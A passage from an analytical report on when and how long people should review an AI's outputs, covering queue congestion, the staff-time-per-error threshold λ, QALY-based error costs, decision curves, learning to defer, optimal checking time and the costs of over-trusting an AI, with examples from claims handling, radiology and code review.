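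Busy periods often bring riskier work too, such as unusual accounts at the end of a quarter. Risky drafts take longer to check and cause more rework, so they add to the congestion. Bartolucci and Vivo work through an example in which tasks keep arriving at the same rate but more of the drafts are risky. The cut-off for checking a draft rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%, so a reviewer would check a draft with a 20% chance of error in the calmer setting and pass it unread in the riskier one. Each decision to skip a draft is sensible given the queue, though it could look careless from outside. Hiring another reviewer would therefore help more than training the existing ones to be more conscientious.

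Busy reviewers should check less, but the model probably exaggerates how much less where errors return to the same team. It keeps the cost of an escaped error fixed as the queue grows, but repairing the error takes reviewer time, which becomes more expensive. If a repair takes 30 minutes on top of the €200, an escaped error costs €458 at 95% utilisation, which lowers the cut-off from 17% to 7.5%.

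### Adjusting review to the backlog

An average congestion price is good enough for planning, but the length of a queue changes from hour to hour. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a service that decides case by case. The AI gives each task a risk score, and the service either accepts the AI's answer or sends the task to a team of reviewers. It should send the task when

expected cost of the AI's error ≥ review fee + shadow price

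The shadow price is how much adding one more case to the queue increases the cost of future delay. It is the congestion price per case rather than per minute.

Each review delays more cases when the backlog is longer, so the service should escalate fewer tasks as the queue grows. Reviewers can check mildly doubtful cases when there is no queue, but when the queue is long, the service should accept the AI's answers on those cases and have reviewers check only the most doubtful ones.

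When the AI becomes less reliable, each automated answer is riskier, which is a reason to escalate more. But the service can also expect more escalations later, which raises the shadow price and is a reason to save capacity. Wang and Rachev prove that the service should escalate more, but they assume that the added harm from errors is at least as large as the rise in the shadow price. They consider this typical of fraud detection and health care, where a missed problem does far more harm than a delay. The assumption is less obviously true of a service already struggling with its queue.

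The paper's last result is a limit on what any rule can achieve. Suppose that ten tasks arrive each minute and reviewers can check six. To keep errors acceptably low, they must check three of the ten when the AI is working normally and nine when it isn't. If the AI is unreliable a fifth of the time, reviewers must check an average of 4.2 tasks a minute. The queue grows while the AI is unreliable and shrinks afterwards. If the AI is unreliable 60% of the time, the average is 6.6, and the service must either let the queue grow indefinitely or allow more errors than it has said it will tolerate, unless it hires reviewers, takes fewer tasks or gets a more reliable AI.

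Much of the earlier research on when an AI should pass cases to people treats each human review as a fixed fee. That suits a company that pays outside workers per task and can always find more of them, but not a hospital department or fraud team, where the number of experts is fixed and each case sent to them delays the others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with one that accounts for the queue, using medical exam questions. Accounting for the queue did not help when the expert could finish each question before the next arrived, but it greatly reduced costs when questions piled up. A fixed fee is therefore a reasonable approximation when reviewers have plenty of spare time.

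The service can respond to its queue without forecasting arrivals. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes using the number of similar posts already waiting to estimate the delay that another would cause. The platform then sends a post to a moderator only if the harm that review could prevent outweighs this estimate. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer, so some rationing is unavoidable. People keep seeing a harmful post while it waits, so a late review prevents less harm.

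It is unclear how much a service would save by adjusting escalation to its backlog. In Wang and Rachev's simulation, the average cost is 58.4 under a rule with a fixed risk threshold and 26.1 under a rule that responds to backlog and reliability, which is supposed to be optimal. But under the fixed rule, reviewers had an average of only 0.22 tasks at any moment, which implies that it sent them fewer than 3% of all tasks. By standard queueing formulas, a fixed rule that sent the riskiest 42% would have an average cost of about 23. That is lower than the cost of the supposedly optimal rule, so something in the simulation must be wrong. The case for escalating less when the queue is long doesn't depend on this simulation, but the simulation isn't a good reason to expect that doing so would halve costs.

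In all three models, reviewers are always right. Real reviewers miss errors and change correct answers to wrong ones, so escalation is worth less than the models predict, especially if they rush when the queue is long.

### Throughput in working services

The clearest field result comes from an eye clinic in Bangladesh that had far more patients than it could see. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105 clinic days to run with or without AI screening. On screening days, an AI examined eligible patients with diabetes for eye disease, and those it cleared went home without seeing a specialist. On the other days, specialists saw everyone. With the AI, the clinic completed 40% more visits by patients with diabetes per specialist-hour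 (1.59 compared with 1.14). Counting all patients, it completed 21% more (4.05 compared with 3.36).

The AI cleared 331 patients without a specialist, and the specialists saw other patients with diabetes in their place. Based on its measured accuracy against human graders, the AI probably missed disease in about 5 of the 331, and specialists would have missed some of those cases too. In a clinic this full, checking every patient the AI had cleared would have kept hundreds of others from being seen, which is a very large loss of throughput. The trial involved only three specialists and measured visits completed, not waiting times. The authors' affiliations include Digital Diagnostics, which makes AI for eye exams.

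Replacing a human reader with AI can create more work at a later stage of review. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested AI as a replacement for the second reader on past mammograms from two London centres. Human readings halved, but cases needing arbitration, in which two readers decide together, rose by 53%. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, they rose by 142%. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the researchers estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, though on the same assumption their reported counts suggest a fall closer to a third. Either would be a large saving, but if only a few senior staff can arbitrate, cases may end up waiting for them instead.

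Extra reviews need not take long, however. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI flagged 1,345 examinations for an extra human review after the usual readings. Readers finished about 90% of these reviews at least as fast as they read a routine mammogram, which takes about 59 seconds. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. At 59 seconds each, the extra reviews would take about 22 hours, or 2 hours per cancer found. A stricter setting would have flagged 896 examinations, including 10 of the 11 with cancer, so readers found only one cancer in the other 449.

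Hospitals may gain little from speeding up review if patients then wait for later tests. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five NHS trusts. On randomly chosen days, an AI moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. The time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals lacked the capacity to report immediately and arrange the next tests. In an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, staff read X-rays at once and sent patients for same-day scans, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. A hospital should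 therefore measure how much review delays the patient's diagnosis or treatment, rather than how long the X-ray waits.

Reported gains in review speed can also be hard to interpret. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then reported the same images with it at least four weeks later. The median reporting time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82. Reporting an image takes only a few minutes, so the 876-minute average probably includes long breaks. For X-rays that the AI classed as normal, radiologists took a median of 12 seconds with its help. The study didn't measure accuracy, so we can't tell whether they checked these images efficiently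 or barely checked them.

AI has given software developers more code to review. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Less experienced contributors submitted more code. The most experienced developers reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own output fell by 19%. Current tools are far more capable than Copilot was then and can produce much more code for people to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a company that told its staff to double their output with AI. The review load grew to match, and AI review largely replaced human review.

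Using AI to help with review doesn't necessarily free up reviewers' time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examines projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, which comments on proposed code changes. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more proposals and about 14% more comments on each. People also submitted about 8% more proposals. The queueing models above hold the arrival rate fixed, so they would overstate how much time faster review saves in a service where submissions rise like this.

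Some teams have responded by reducing the number of cases sent for review. Xu and colleagues note that in January 2026 the open-source project cURL stopped paying outsiders to report security flaws, after AI-generated reports took up its reviewers' time without revealing flaws they could fix.

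## Setting the threshold: how much accuracy an hour of staff time must buy

In the claims office, λ was €60 ÷ €200, or 0.3 errors avoided per hour. Any service that can put a price on an hour and on an error can do the same division. If an hour of staff time is worth w and an error costs E, a review that takes c hours and avoids Δ errors is worthwhile when

E × Δ > w × c

Dividing both sides by E and by c gives Δ/c > w/E, so

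λ = value of an hour of staff time ÷ cost of one error

Scarce staff raise λ and costly errors lower it.

The €60 covers only the cost of employing a reviewer. If reviewers are busy, each hour of review also delays other claims, so the insurer should add the congestion price. Suppose this is 50 cents a minute, as it would be at about 82% utilisation if each minute a claim waits costs 2 cents. An hour is then worth €90 and λ rises to 0.45. The three-minute check still avoids 0.4 errors an hour, so it now loses 50 cents a claim instead of gaining €1. It stops being worthwhile once an hour is worth more than €80. A one-minute check, which avoids 0.9 errors an hour, still passes and would also shorten the queue.

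The insurer must count the delay only once. Ferrario and colleagues list reduced throughput as part of the interaction cost, so an organisation that follows them has already included it in c. The claims office could instead measure the whole cost in money, as €3 of pay and €1.50 of delay per claim. The threshold λ is then 1 ÷ €200, or 0.005 errors per euro. Review avoids 0.02 errors for €4.50, or 0.0044 per euro, so it still falls short.

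### Whether hospitals should have a high threshold

Ferrario and colleagues cite "high-risk institutions such as hospitals" as places with a high λ, reasoning that the time people spend working with the AI is expensive there. They expect a lower λ in training and in low-stakes work. They are right about time but don't account for the harm from errors. Doctors' hours are scarce, which raises λ, but medical errors can do great harm, which lowers it. Whether a hospital's λ is higher than an insurer's depends on whether the two differ more in the scarcity of staff time or in the harm errors do.

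Suppose a radiologist's hour is worth €240, four times as much as a claims reviewer's, and a missed fracture costs €4,000, twenty times as much as a wrong claims decision. The hospital's λ is then 240 ÷ 4,000 = 0.06, a fifth of the insurer's 0.3. The hospital should pay for review that avoids one missed fracture every 16 hours, while the insurer should spend no more than 3 hours 20 minutes of review per error avoided. For the hospital to have the higher λ, the radiologist's hour would have to be worth more than €1,200. That could happen on a night when a major accident fills the emergency department, but it would be unusual.

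A hospital also has more than one λ. If the same radiologist checks billing codes that an AI has suggested, and a wrong code costs €100 to fix, an hour of checking must avoid 2.4 errors to cover its cost, so the hospital should probably give that job to someone whose time costs less.

The low-stakes example has the same problem in reverse. λ rises when errors matter less, so low-stakes work should have a low λ only if the reviewer's time is cheap enough to offset that rise. Training may well meet this condition, because a trainee who checks an AI's answers also learns, which offsets part of the cost of the hour.

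A hospital could easily take the statement as advice. If it set a high λ because its work is dangerous, it would drop checks where errors do the most harm.

### Setting λ by an internal rule

Ferrario and colleagues suggest choosing λ by writing an internal rule, borrowing an existing standard, or consulting the people involved. The simplest is an internal rule that staff add a minute of expert review only if it reduces loss by at least a stated amount. For example, the insurer could require each added minute of checking per claim to avoid at least 0.5 errors per hundred claims, which is 0.005 errors a minute, or λ = 0.3 an hour. The first minute of the claims check meets this threshold because it avoids 1.5 errors per hundred claims, but the second avoids only 0.4 and falls short.

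A manager can write such a rule without estimating the cost of an error, but the rule still implies one. At €60 an hour, a λ of 0.3 implies that avoiding an error is worth €200. If the insurer's fraud team works to a λ of 0.05, the implied value is €1,200. That may be justified, because a missed fraud can cost far more than an ordinary mistake. But if the errors are equally costly, the insurer is wasting time, because an hour moved from the fraud team's least productive checks to claims checks that just meet the threshold would avoid 0.3 errors instead of 0.05.

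A rule can also go out of date. The insurer may have chosen 0.3 when its reviewers had time to spare, and still be using it after their queue has raised the value of an hour to €90. Ferrario and colleagues recommend that organisations report λ, how they chose it, and how often they will reassess it. Readers need to know λ to judge a claim that review is efficient.

### Borrowing a standard from health economics

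Medicine already has a standard that hospitals can borrow, the most a health service will pay for one QALY. Converting it into errors per hour requires an estimate of how much health an error destroys:

λ = cost of an hour ÷ (value of a QALY × QALYs lost per error)

Suppose a hospital specialist's hour costs £120 and an AI's typical error delays a diagnosis, so that the patient loses 0.02 QALYs, or about a week in full health. At £25,000 per QALY, the lower end of NICE's range, the error costs £500. To break even, an hour of review must avoid 120 ÷ 500 = 0.24 errors, or about one every four hours.

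British public bodies use several values for a QALY, and λ depends heavily on which one the hospital picks. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) reports that the UK health department (DHSC) appraises policies at £70,000 per QALY, a figure from the Treasury's Green Book. A much lower figure is based on the health that patients lose when the NHS diverts money from their care. ABPI's *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?* cites a 2015 research estimate of £12,936 per QALY, which varied widely between diseases. DHSC rounds such estimates to £15,000, which ABPI adjusts for inflation to £19,085. ABPI represents drug companies, which gain from higher thresholds.

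| Value of a QALY | What it represents | Cost of an error | λ (errors per hour) | Most hours worth spending per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £19,085 | Care the NHS gives up elsewhere | £382 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| £25,000 | Lower end of NICE's range | £500 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| £35,000 | Upper end of NICE's range | £700 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| £70,000 | Green Book value | £1,400 | 0.09 | 11.7 |

The first row is the most defensible for a hospital with a fixed budget. If £19,085 spent elsewhere in the NHS produces one QALY, £120 produces 0.0063 QALYs. An hour of review must gain at least that much, which means correcting 0.31 errors at 0.02 QALYs each.

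If society values a QALY at £70,000, it should also value each QALY given up elsewhere at £70,000. DHSC's *2026 Statutory Scheme for Branded Medicines* (2026), which assesses a change in drug pricing, does this for lost NHS income by converting the money into QALYs and multiplying them by what society would pay for each. On that method, the £120 hour of staff time costs society about £440 in lost health and the error costs £1,400, so λ is 0.31 again. A hospital that valued the error at £1,400 but the hour at only £120 would pay for far too much review.

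NICE's range is also partly a political choice. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the UK science department, DSIT (2026), explained that a life sciences deal with the United States commits the government to raising the range, which was previously £20,000 to £30,000. At the old lower limit, λ in the example would have been 0.30 instead of 0.24. A trade deal can therefore make an hour of review look like better value even if the AI, the doctors and the patients stay the same. The higher range applies only to technologies that NICE formally appraises, and NICE is waiting to hear whether the government will extend it to other guidance, including guidance on digital products. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, so there may be several standards to borrow even from one institution.

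The borrowed standard is still useful when the answer is clear-cut. At the end of the MASAI trial's uncertainty range most favourable to a second radiologist, the second reading would avoid one late cancer diagnosis for every €7,900 of reading time. At NICE's upper limit of about €40,000 per QALY, it would be worth paying for only if a late diagnosis deprived the woman of at least 0.2 QALYs, or roughly ten weeks in full health. Doctors can debate whether it does more easily than they can debate a value for λ directly.

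### Asking the people affected

An organisation can also set λ by consulting experts, the people its decisions affect, and those who oversee it. Ferrario and colleagues recommend this for high-stakes uses where people's acceptance of the process matters. They also want the organisation to record its reasons so that auditors can examine them.

Few people could give a value for λ, so it is better to ask them how many hours of checking are worth spending to prevent one wrong decision. Suppose the insurer's managers say 3 hours, its complaints staff say 5 and a group representing claimants says 12, which correspond to λ values of 0.33, 0.20 and 0.08. The three-minute check takes 2.5 hours per error avoided, so all of them would keep it and the insurer doesn't need to settle the disagreement. If a proposed second opinion took 6 hours per error avoided, only the claimants' group would want it,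 and the insurer would have to decide whose answer should count.

Claimants may give a high number because they don't pay the reviewers, although reviews can still raise their premiums and lengthen their waits. At 3 minutes a check, 12 hours is 240 checks. The insurer could ask the group whether it would accept 240 more checks, and the delay they cause, to prevent one wrong decision. If the answer falls to 7 hours, the group still wants the second opinion but has now taken the premiums and waits into account.

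The result also depends on who attends. A claimants' group may consist mainly of people whose claims were wrongly refused, with few whose claims were handled correctly but slowly. An insurer could reduce this bias by inviting claimants at random.

### When some errors are worse than others

A single λ weights all errors equally, but a missed cancer is much worse than a needless biopsy. Vickers and Elkin (2006) developed decision curve analysis to compare prediction models using different weights for misses and false alarms.

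Their method starts with the threshold probability, p, the lowest risk of disease at which a patient would choose treatment or a further test. Someone who would have a biopsy at a 10% risk, but not at a lower one, accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found. That person is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. In general, one false alarm cancels p/(1 − p) of a correctly detected case, so

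net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of people tested, true positives are the ill people the test flags, and false positives are the healthy people it flags.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of 100 men who might need a prostate biopsy, 25 of whom have an aggressive cancer. Biopsying all of them finds every cancer but puts 75 men through a needless procedure. Using a blood marker would cut the needless biopsies to 50 but miss three cancers. At a threshold of 10%, biopsying everyone is slightly better, with a net benefit of 16.7 per hundred men compared with 16.4 for the marker. At 20%, the marker is better, with a net benefit of 9.5 compared with 6.3.

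Doctors disagree about the right threshold, so Vickers and colleagues calculate net benefit over a range of plausible values and plot it as a decision curve. In their example, a urologist rules out thresholds below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their cancer risk were above 20%. If one option is best throughout the range, doctors don't need to agree on an exact threshold.

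The method can also include the burden of the test, which Vickers and colleagues call test harm. They ask doctors how many tests they would do at most to find one true case if the test were perfect. A doctor who would order at most 30 scans to find one cancer is treating the burden of each scan as 1/30 of the benefit of finding a cancer, so the analysis subtracts 0.033 from the net benefit. Human review can take the place of the scan in this calculation.

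Suppose an AI reads the X-rays of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a disease, and flags patients for a follow-up scan. The AI alone flags 45 ill patients and 100 healthy ones. If a radiologist checks every result, 43 ill patients and 60 healthy ones are flagged. Review prevents 40 needless scans but misses two more ill patients. If every error counts equally, review cuts errors from 105 to 67.

Suppose the hospital would do at most 500 reviews to find one case. The test harm is then 1/500 per patient, or 2 cases per 1,000. If a review takes 3 minutes, 500 reviews take 25 hours, so λ is one case per 25 hours. The test harm equals λ times the interaction cost, which here is the 3 minutes of review time.

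| Threshold probability | A missed case is as bad as | Gain from review per 1,000 patients | Gain after subtracting test harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 needless scans | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| 10% | 9 needless scans | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 4 needless scans | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Review is worthwhile only if a missed case is less than ten times as bad as a needless scan. People who consider missed cases very harmful would presumably accept more than 500 reviews to find one, but at the 5% threshold they would have to accept 9,500, or 475 hours of checking. If the missed cases come from the radiologist overruling the AI when it flags a patient, it is better at that threshold to stop the radiologist from doing so.

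Review could be worth more when scanners are scarce. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, by Singh, Shah and Vickers, adapts the method to services with limited resources. Suppose the hospital in the example can scan only 90 of the 1,000 patients and picks them at random from those flagged. It would scan about 28 ill patients without review and about 38 with it. At a 10% threshold, the gain from review rises from 2.4 to about 10.7 per 1,000, because each false alarm that the radiologist removes frees a scan for someone who may be ill. A sensible hospital would scan the highest-risk patients first, so the real difference would probably be smaller.

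Some organisations refuse to trade certain errors against time. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) considers a law firm choosing how thoroughly its lawyers should check an AI's legal research. The firm can compare the lawyers' minutes with the number of defects left in the final work, but it may decide that no saving of time justifies a citation that nobody can trace. Taken literally, this rule sets λ at zero for that error and would justify endless checking. In practice, the firm can require a lawyer to look up every citation once and use an ordinary λ to decide how long to spend on everything else.

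### Errors that other people pay for

An organisation that pays for review but not for all the harm its errors cause will set λ too high. Suppose a wrong claims decision costs €200, of which the insurer bears €120 in complaints and corrections and claimants bear €80. If the insurer counts only its own costs, it sets λ at 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5 and drops the three-minute check. It should keep the check, because λ is 60 ÷ 200 = 0.3 when claimants' costs are included.

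Outsiders also bear the cost of delay, and an insurer that ignores what both delay and errors cost them makes two mistakes that partly cancel. If an hour of review costs other claimants €30 in delay, the full λ is 90 ÷ 200 = 0.45, close to the insurer's 0.5. The insurer's λ is slightly too high because outsiders bear 40% of the cost of an error but only a third of the cost of an hour of review. If they bore a larger share of the cost of the hour than of the error, the insurer's λ would be too low and it would do too much review.

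The distortion is worst when the organisation profits from an error. An insurer loses €1,000 if it wrongly pays a claim for that amount, but if it wrongly refuses the claim, it keeps the money unless the claimant appeals. It therefore has a financial reason to check payments and leave refusals alone, although a wrong refusal may harm the claimant much more than a wrong payment harms the insurer.

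The simplest remedy is to include harm to outsiders in the value of preventing an error, as DHSC does when it counts patients' lost health as well as money. A public body may have to do this under its own appraisal rules. A private company has less reason to, especially if its competitors don't.

The law can give the organisation a reason to reduce the harm by making it pay for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, which holds that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties could reduce it, any party the law leaves out will tend to do too little. In the claims office, full compensation would raise the insurer's cost per error from €120 to €200 and lower λ to 0.3.

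But many people affected by an error never discover it or can't prove it. If only one in four wronged claimants recovers the €80, the insurer's expected cost per error is €140 and λ is 0.43, so the insurer still drops the check. The check pays for itself only if more than three in eight succeed. Alternatively, a court could award each successful claimant four times the loss, which would restore the right incentive on average but overcompensate those who win.

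*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) recounts that the European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive from its work programme in February 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, still makes proof easier in some cases. It requires disclosure of evidence, and it lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This helps people who sue over a defective product, but it does much less for a claimant whose insurer bought a sound AI and then checked its answers too briefly.

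Contracts can fill part of the gap, for example by making a supplier pay if the human review it promised proves ineffective. The payment can be only as large as a court will enforce, and the person harmed is usually not a party to the contract.

Liability can also fall on the wrong person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that the person who approves the last step may be liable while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. Such reviewers have good reason to spend longer checking than λ justifies, and the designer has little reason to fix the fault, even if doing so would cost less than the extra checking.

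## Choosing which cases to review and how long to check them

When the AI's mistakes clustered in claims with handwritten receipts, the insurer avoided more errors in less time by checking only those claims. Without such an obvious cluster, it can still check the claims the AI is most likely to have wrong if it can estimate the chance of error for each one.

### When one case is worth checking

A reviewer should check a case when

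chance of an AI error × catch rate × cost of an error > cost of checking

In the claims office, reviewers catch half of the AI's errors and an error costs €200. A €3 check therefore pays if the chance of an error is above 3 ÷ (0.5 × 200) = 3%. This version leaves out the right answers that reviewers spoil. If q is the chance of an error, s the catch rate and f the false override rate, the full condition is

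(qs − (1 − q)f) × cost of an error > cost of checking

A false override rate of 1.06% raises the cutoff from 3% to 5%. When reviewers are busy, the delay to other claims raises the cutoff further.

Suppose the AI attaches a chance of error to each claim, and that these chances are calibrated, meaning that it gets 9% of the claims marked 9% wrong. Its 60 errors per 1,000 claims might divide up like this:

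| Chance of error | Claims | AI errors | Errors avoided by checking | Gain after paying for the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 | −3.9 | −€2,870 |
| 9% | 200 | 18 | 7.1 | €810 |
| 35% | 100 | 35 | 16.8 | €3,060 |

Checking all 1,000 claims avoids 20 errors in 50 hours, for a net gain of €1,000. Checking only the 300 riskier claims avoids about 24 errors in 15 hours, for a net gain of about €3,870. Seven in ten checks lose money when every claim is checked, but checking everything still looks acceptable because the average claim has a 6% chance of error, just above the cutoff.

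C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* gives a rule of this kind for systems that recognize patterns, such as printed characters, and can reject a pattern instead of classifying it. For a given number of rejections, a system makes the fewest errors if it rejects every pattern whose chance of being misclassified exceeds a fixed level. If a rejection is t times as bad as an error, the best level is t.

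For the claims office, Chow's rule sets the cutoff t at 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%. This is below the 5% break-even point because the rule includes only the cost of rejecting a prediction, as if whoever handled the rejected case always got it right. An insurer using it with these reviewers would lose money on every claim with a chance of error between 1.5% and 5%.

### Training a model to hand over cases

A single cutoff ignores whether a reviewer can correct the AI's error. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of misjudging a claim because the receipt is too faded for either the AI or a reviewer to read. The reviewer's time would be better used on another claim with only a 10% chance of error, where the mistake would come from a phrase that any experienced claims handler would recognise.

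Learning to defer is a way to find cases where people do better than the AI. Developers train a model to estimate this from past cases that have both the right answers and people's answers. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, trace the idea from classifiers that can abstain to a 2020 method by Mozannar and Sontag, which trains one system both to predict and to decide when to hand a case to a person. Later versions also choose which of several experts should get the case.

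This approach has a weakness, because people's accuracy depends on what information they see. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used only the answers of people who saw no AI signal to predict the accuracy of people who saw a simple three-level one. For statements the AI rated as probably false, the predicted accuracy was 61% and the actual accuracy was 73%. For those it rated as probably true, the figures were 74% and 78%. A system trained on people's unaided answers could therefore send them the wrong cases.

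*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* describes a system that learns how people respond to different presentations of the AI's advice. For each case, the system adds the expected penalty for the final answer to any penalty for asking a person, then picks the option with the lowest total. An organisation can change the penalty for asking without retraining the system, which is useful if its staff are busier on some days than others.

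The researchers tested the method on a sarcasm-recognition task, using a simulator fitted to real people's answers. The AI alone was right 77.6% of the time. Consulting a person on every case gave at most 73.3%. The more accurate of two versions of the method involved people as follows:

| Cost of asking a person, in errors | Cases sent to a person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 80.6% |
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 79.6% |
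| 0.2 | 1.6% | 78.0% |

The system relied less on people as the cost of their time rose. Even when that cost was zero, it left people out of nine in ten cases. On those cases, asking a person was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

### How long to check

A reviewer who decides to check a case must also decide when to stop. Lijo models this decision with search theory, which naval researchers developed in the 1940s. An AI's draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, a reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find it (Bartolucci and Vivo used κ for a rate). Repairing an error takes R minutes, and an error that gets through takes up C minutes later.

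Finding an error saves C − R minutes. At the start of a check, the reviewer finds errors at a rate of q/κ a minute, so each minute of checking saves q(C − R)/κ minutes. That is more than the minute it costs only if q is above

q† = κ/(C − R)

As the check goes on, the chance that the draft still contains an unfound error falls. After V minutes it is q × e^(−V/κ), and the reviewer should stop when it reaches q†. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

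V = κ ln(q/q†)

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and C = 600 minutes, so a missed error loses ten hours. Checking takes more time than it saves below the threshold q† = 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%.

| AI error rate | Minutes of checking | Errors that get through | Total expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 25.8 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 18.3 |
| 3% | 6.3 | 0.85% | 11.6 |
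| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 5.9 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the reviewer saves 17 minutes a draft, but customers receive just as many errors as before. The reviewer always stops when another minute of checking would no longer be worth the time, and the error rate remaining at that point doesn't depend on the AI's initial error rate. Improving the AI therefore shortens review at first, and reduces the errors customers receive only after the AI's error rate falls below q†, when the reviewer no longer checks at all.

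Making errors easier to find improves quality before that point. If the software links each figure to its source and κ falls to 2.5 minutes, q† halves to 0.42%. At a 10% AI error rate, the best check then takes 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3 and lets through half as many errors. This is a good reason to spend money on the review screen as well as on the AI.

The floor on errors is exact only if a reviewer can keep searching indefinitely with the same chance of success each minute. But a brief with nine figures has only nine things to check, and a reviewer who checks them all may miss no errors. Lijo also calculated that if the reviewer stops at the first error found, the share of errors that get through varies a little, from 0.84% at a 2% AI error rate to 0.60% at 30%. A better AI would then slightly worsen the finished work. The model also leaves out false overrides, which would raise the level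 at which checking becomes worthwhile.

### What over-trust costs

The best checking time depends on q, the AI's error rate, which reviewers have to estimate. Suppose the AI errs in 10% of drafts but the reviewer believes it errs in 1%. The reviewer then checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12.3 minutes, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. Including repairs, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes a draft, but the extra errors take up about 46, for a net loss of about 34 minutes. A manager who timed only the reviewer would see this as an improvement.

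In general, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still checks for some time, loses

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes a draft. Overestimating the error rate also wastes time, but much less. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is loses about 7 minutes a draft in this example. Reviewers who are unsure how good an AI is should therefore err on the side of distrust.

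Lijo, an independent researcher, tested parts of the model in October 2026. The reviewers were again AI models, not people, and they checked financial briefs. Their instructions again counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600, so checking all nine figures in a brief was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

When Lijo told the reviewers the true error rate, they checked more as it rose. In 96% of reviews they checked either everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase. At a 2% error rate, three in four checked nothing. At 5%, just over half checked every figure, and from 10% upwards all of them did.

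Lijo then gave the reviewers 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% and told them it was 3%. In 29 of the 40 reviews they looked nothing up, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When they knew the true rate, none did. Going by the times given in the instructions, believing the 3% rate saved 21 minutes a draft and caused 135 minutes of damage. Telling the reviewers to treat the rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews they called it unverified and then checked nothing.

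The test confirms that over-trust can make work faster but worse, at least for one AI model doing arithmetic with costs given in its instructions. People seldom have such exact costs and may respond less mechanically. But the result is directly relevant to an organisation that uses one AI to check another, because a wrong figure in the reviewing AI's instructions could make it skip most of its checks.

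### When the reviewer doesn't bear the cost of errors

In Lijo's model, the reviewer counts the whole loss from a missed error, but an employee may not. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides both whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. As in Lijo's model, extra checking finds fewer and fewer errors. The worker gains less from success and loses less from failure than the employer does, so the best choice for the worker can be a bad one for the employer.

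Small differences between workers can then produce very different behaviour. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative set-up, the worker is right 75% of the time without AI, and the AI is right 65% of the time. Suppose a worker could find at most 23% of the AI's errors with full effort. If doing a task by hand takes this worker 1.3 units of effort, the best choice is to do every task by hand. If it takes 1.5 units, the best choice is to hand every task to the AI and check nothing, which lowers accuracy from 75% to 65%. A better checker, who could find up to 67% of the errors, would also use the AI but check its work, and would be right about 81% of the time.

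For the worker who checks poorly, the effort saved outweighs the personal consequences of the extra failures. No one in this example is lazy or mistaken about the AI. If that worker bore the employer's full gains and losses, doing the task by hand would again be the better choice. An organisation that calculates an ideal checking time therefore still has to find out whether its reviewers have reason to follow it.

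### Two cutoffs and a fixed budget

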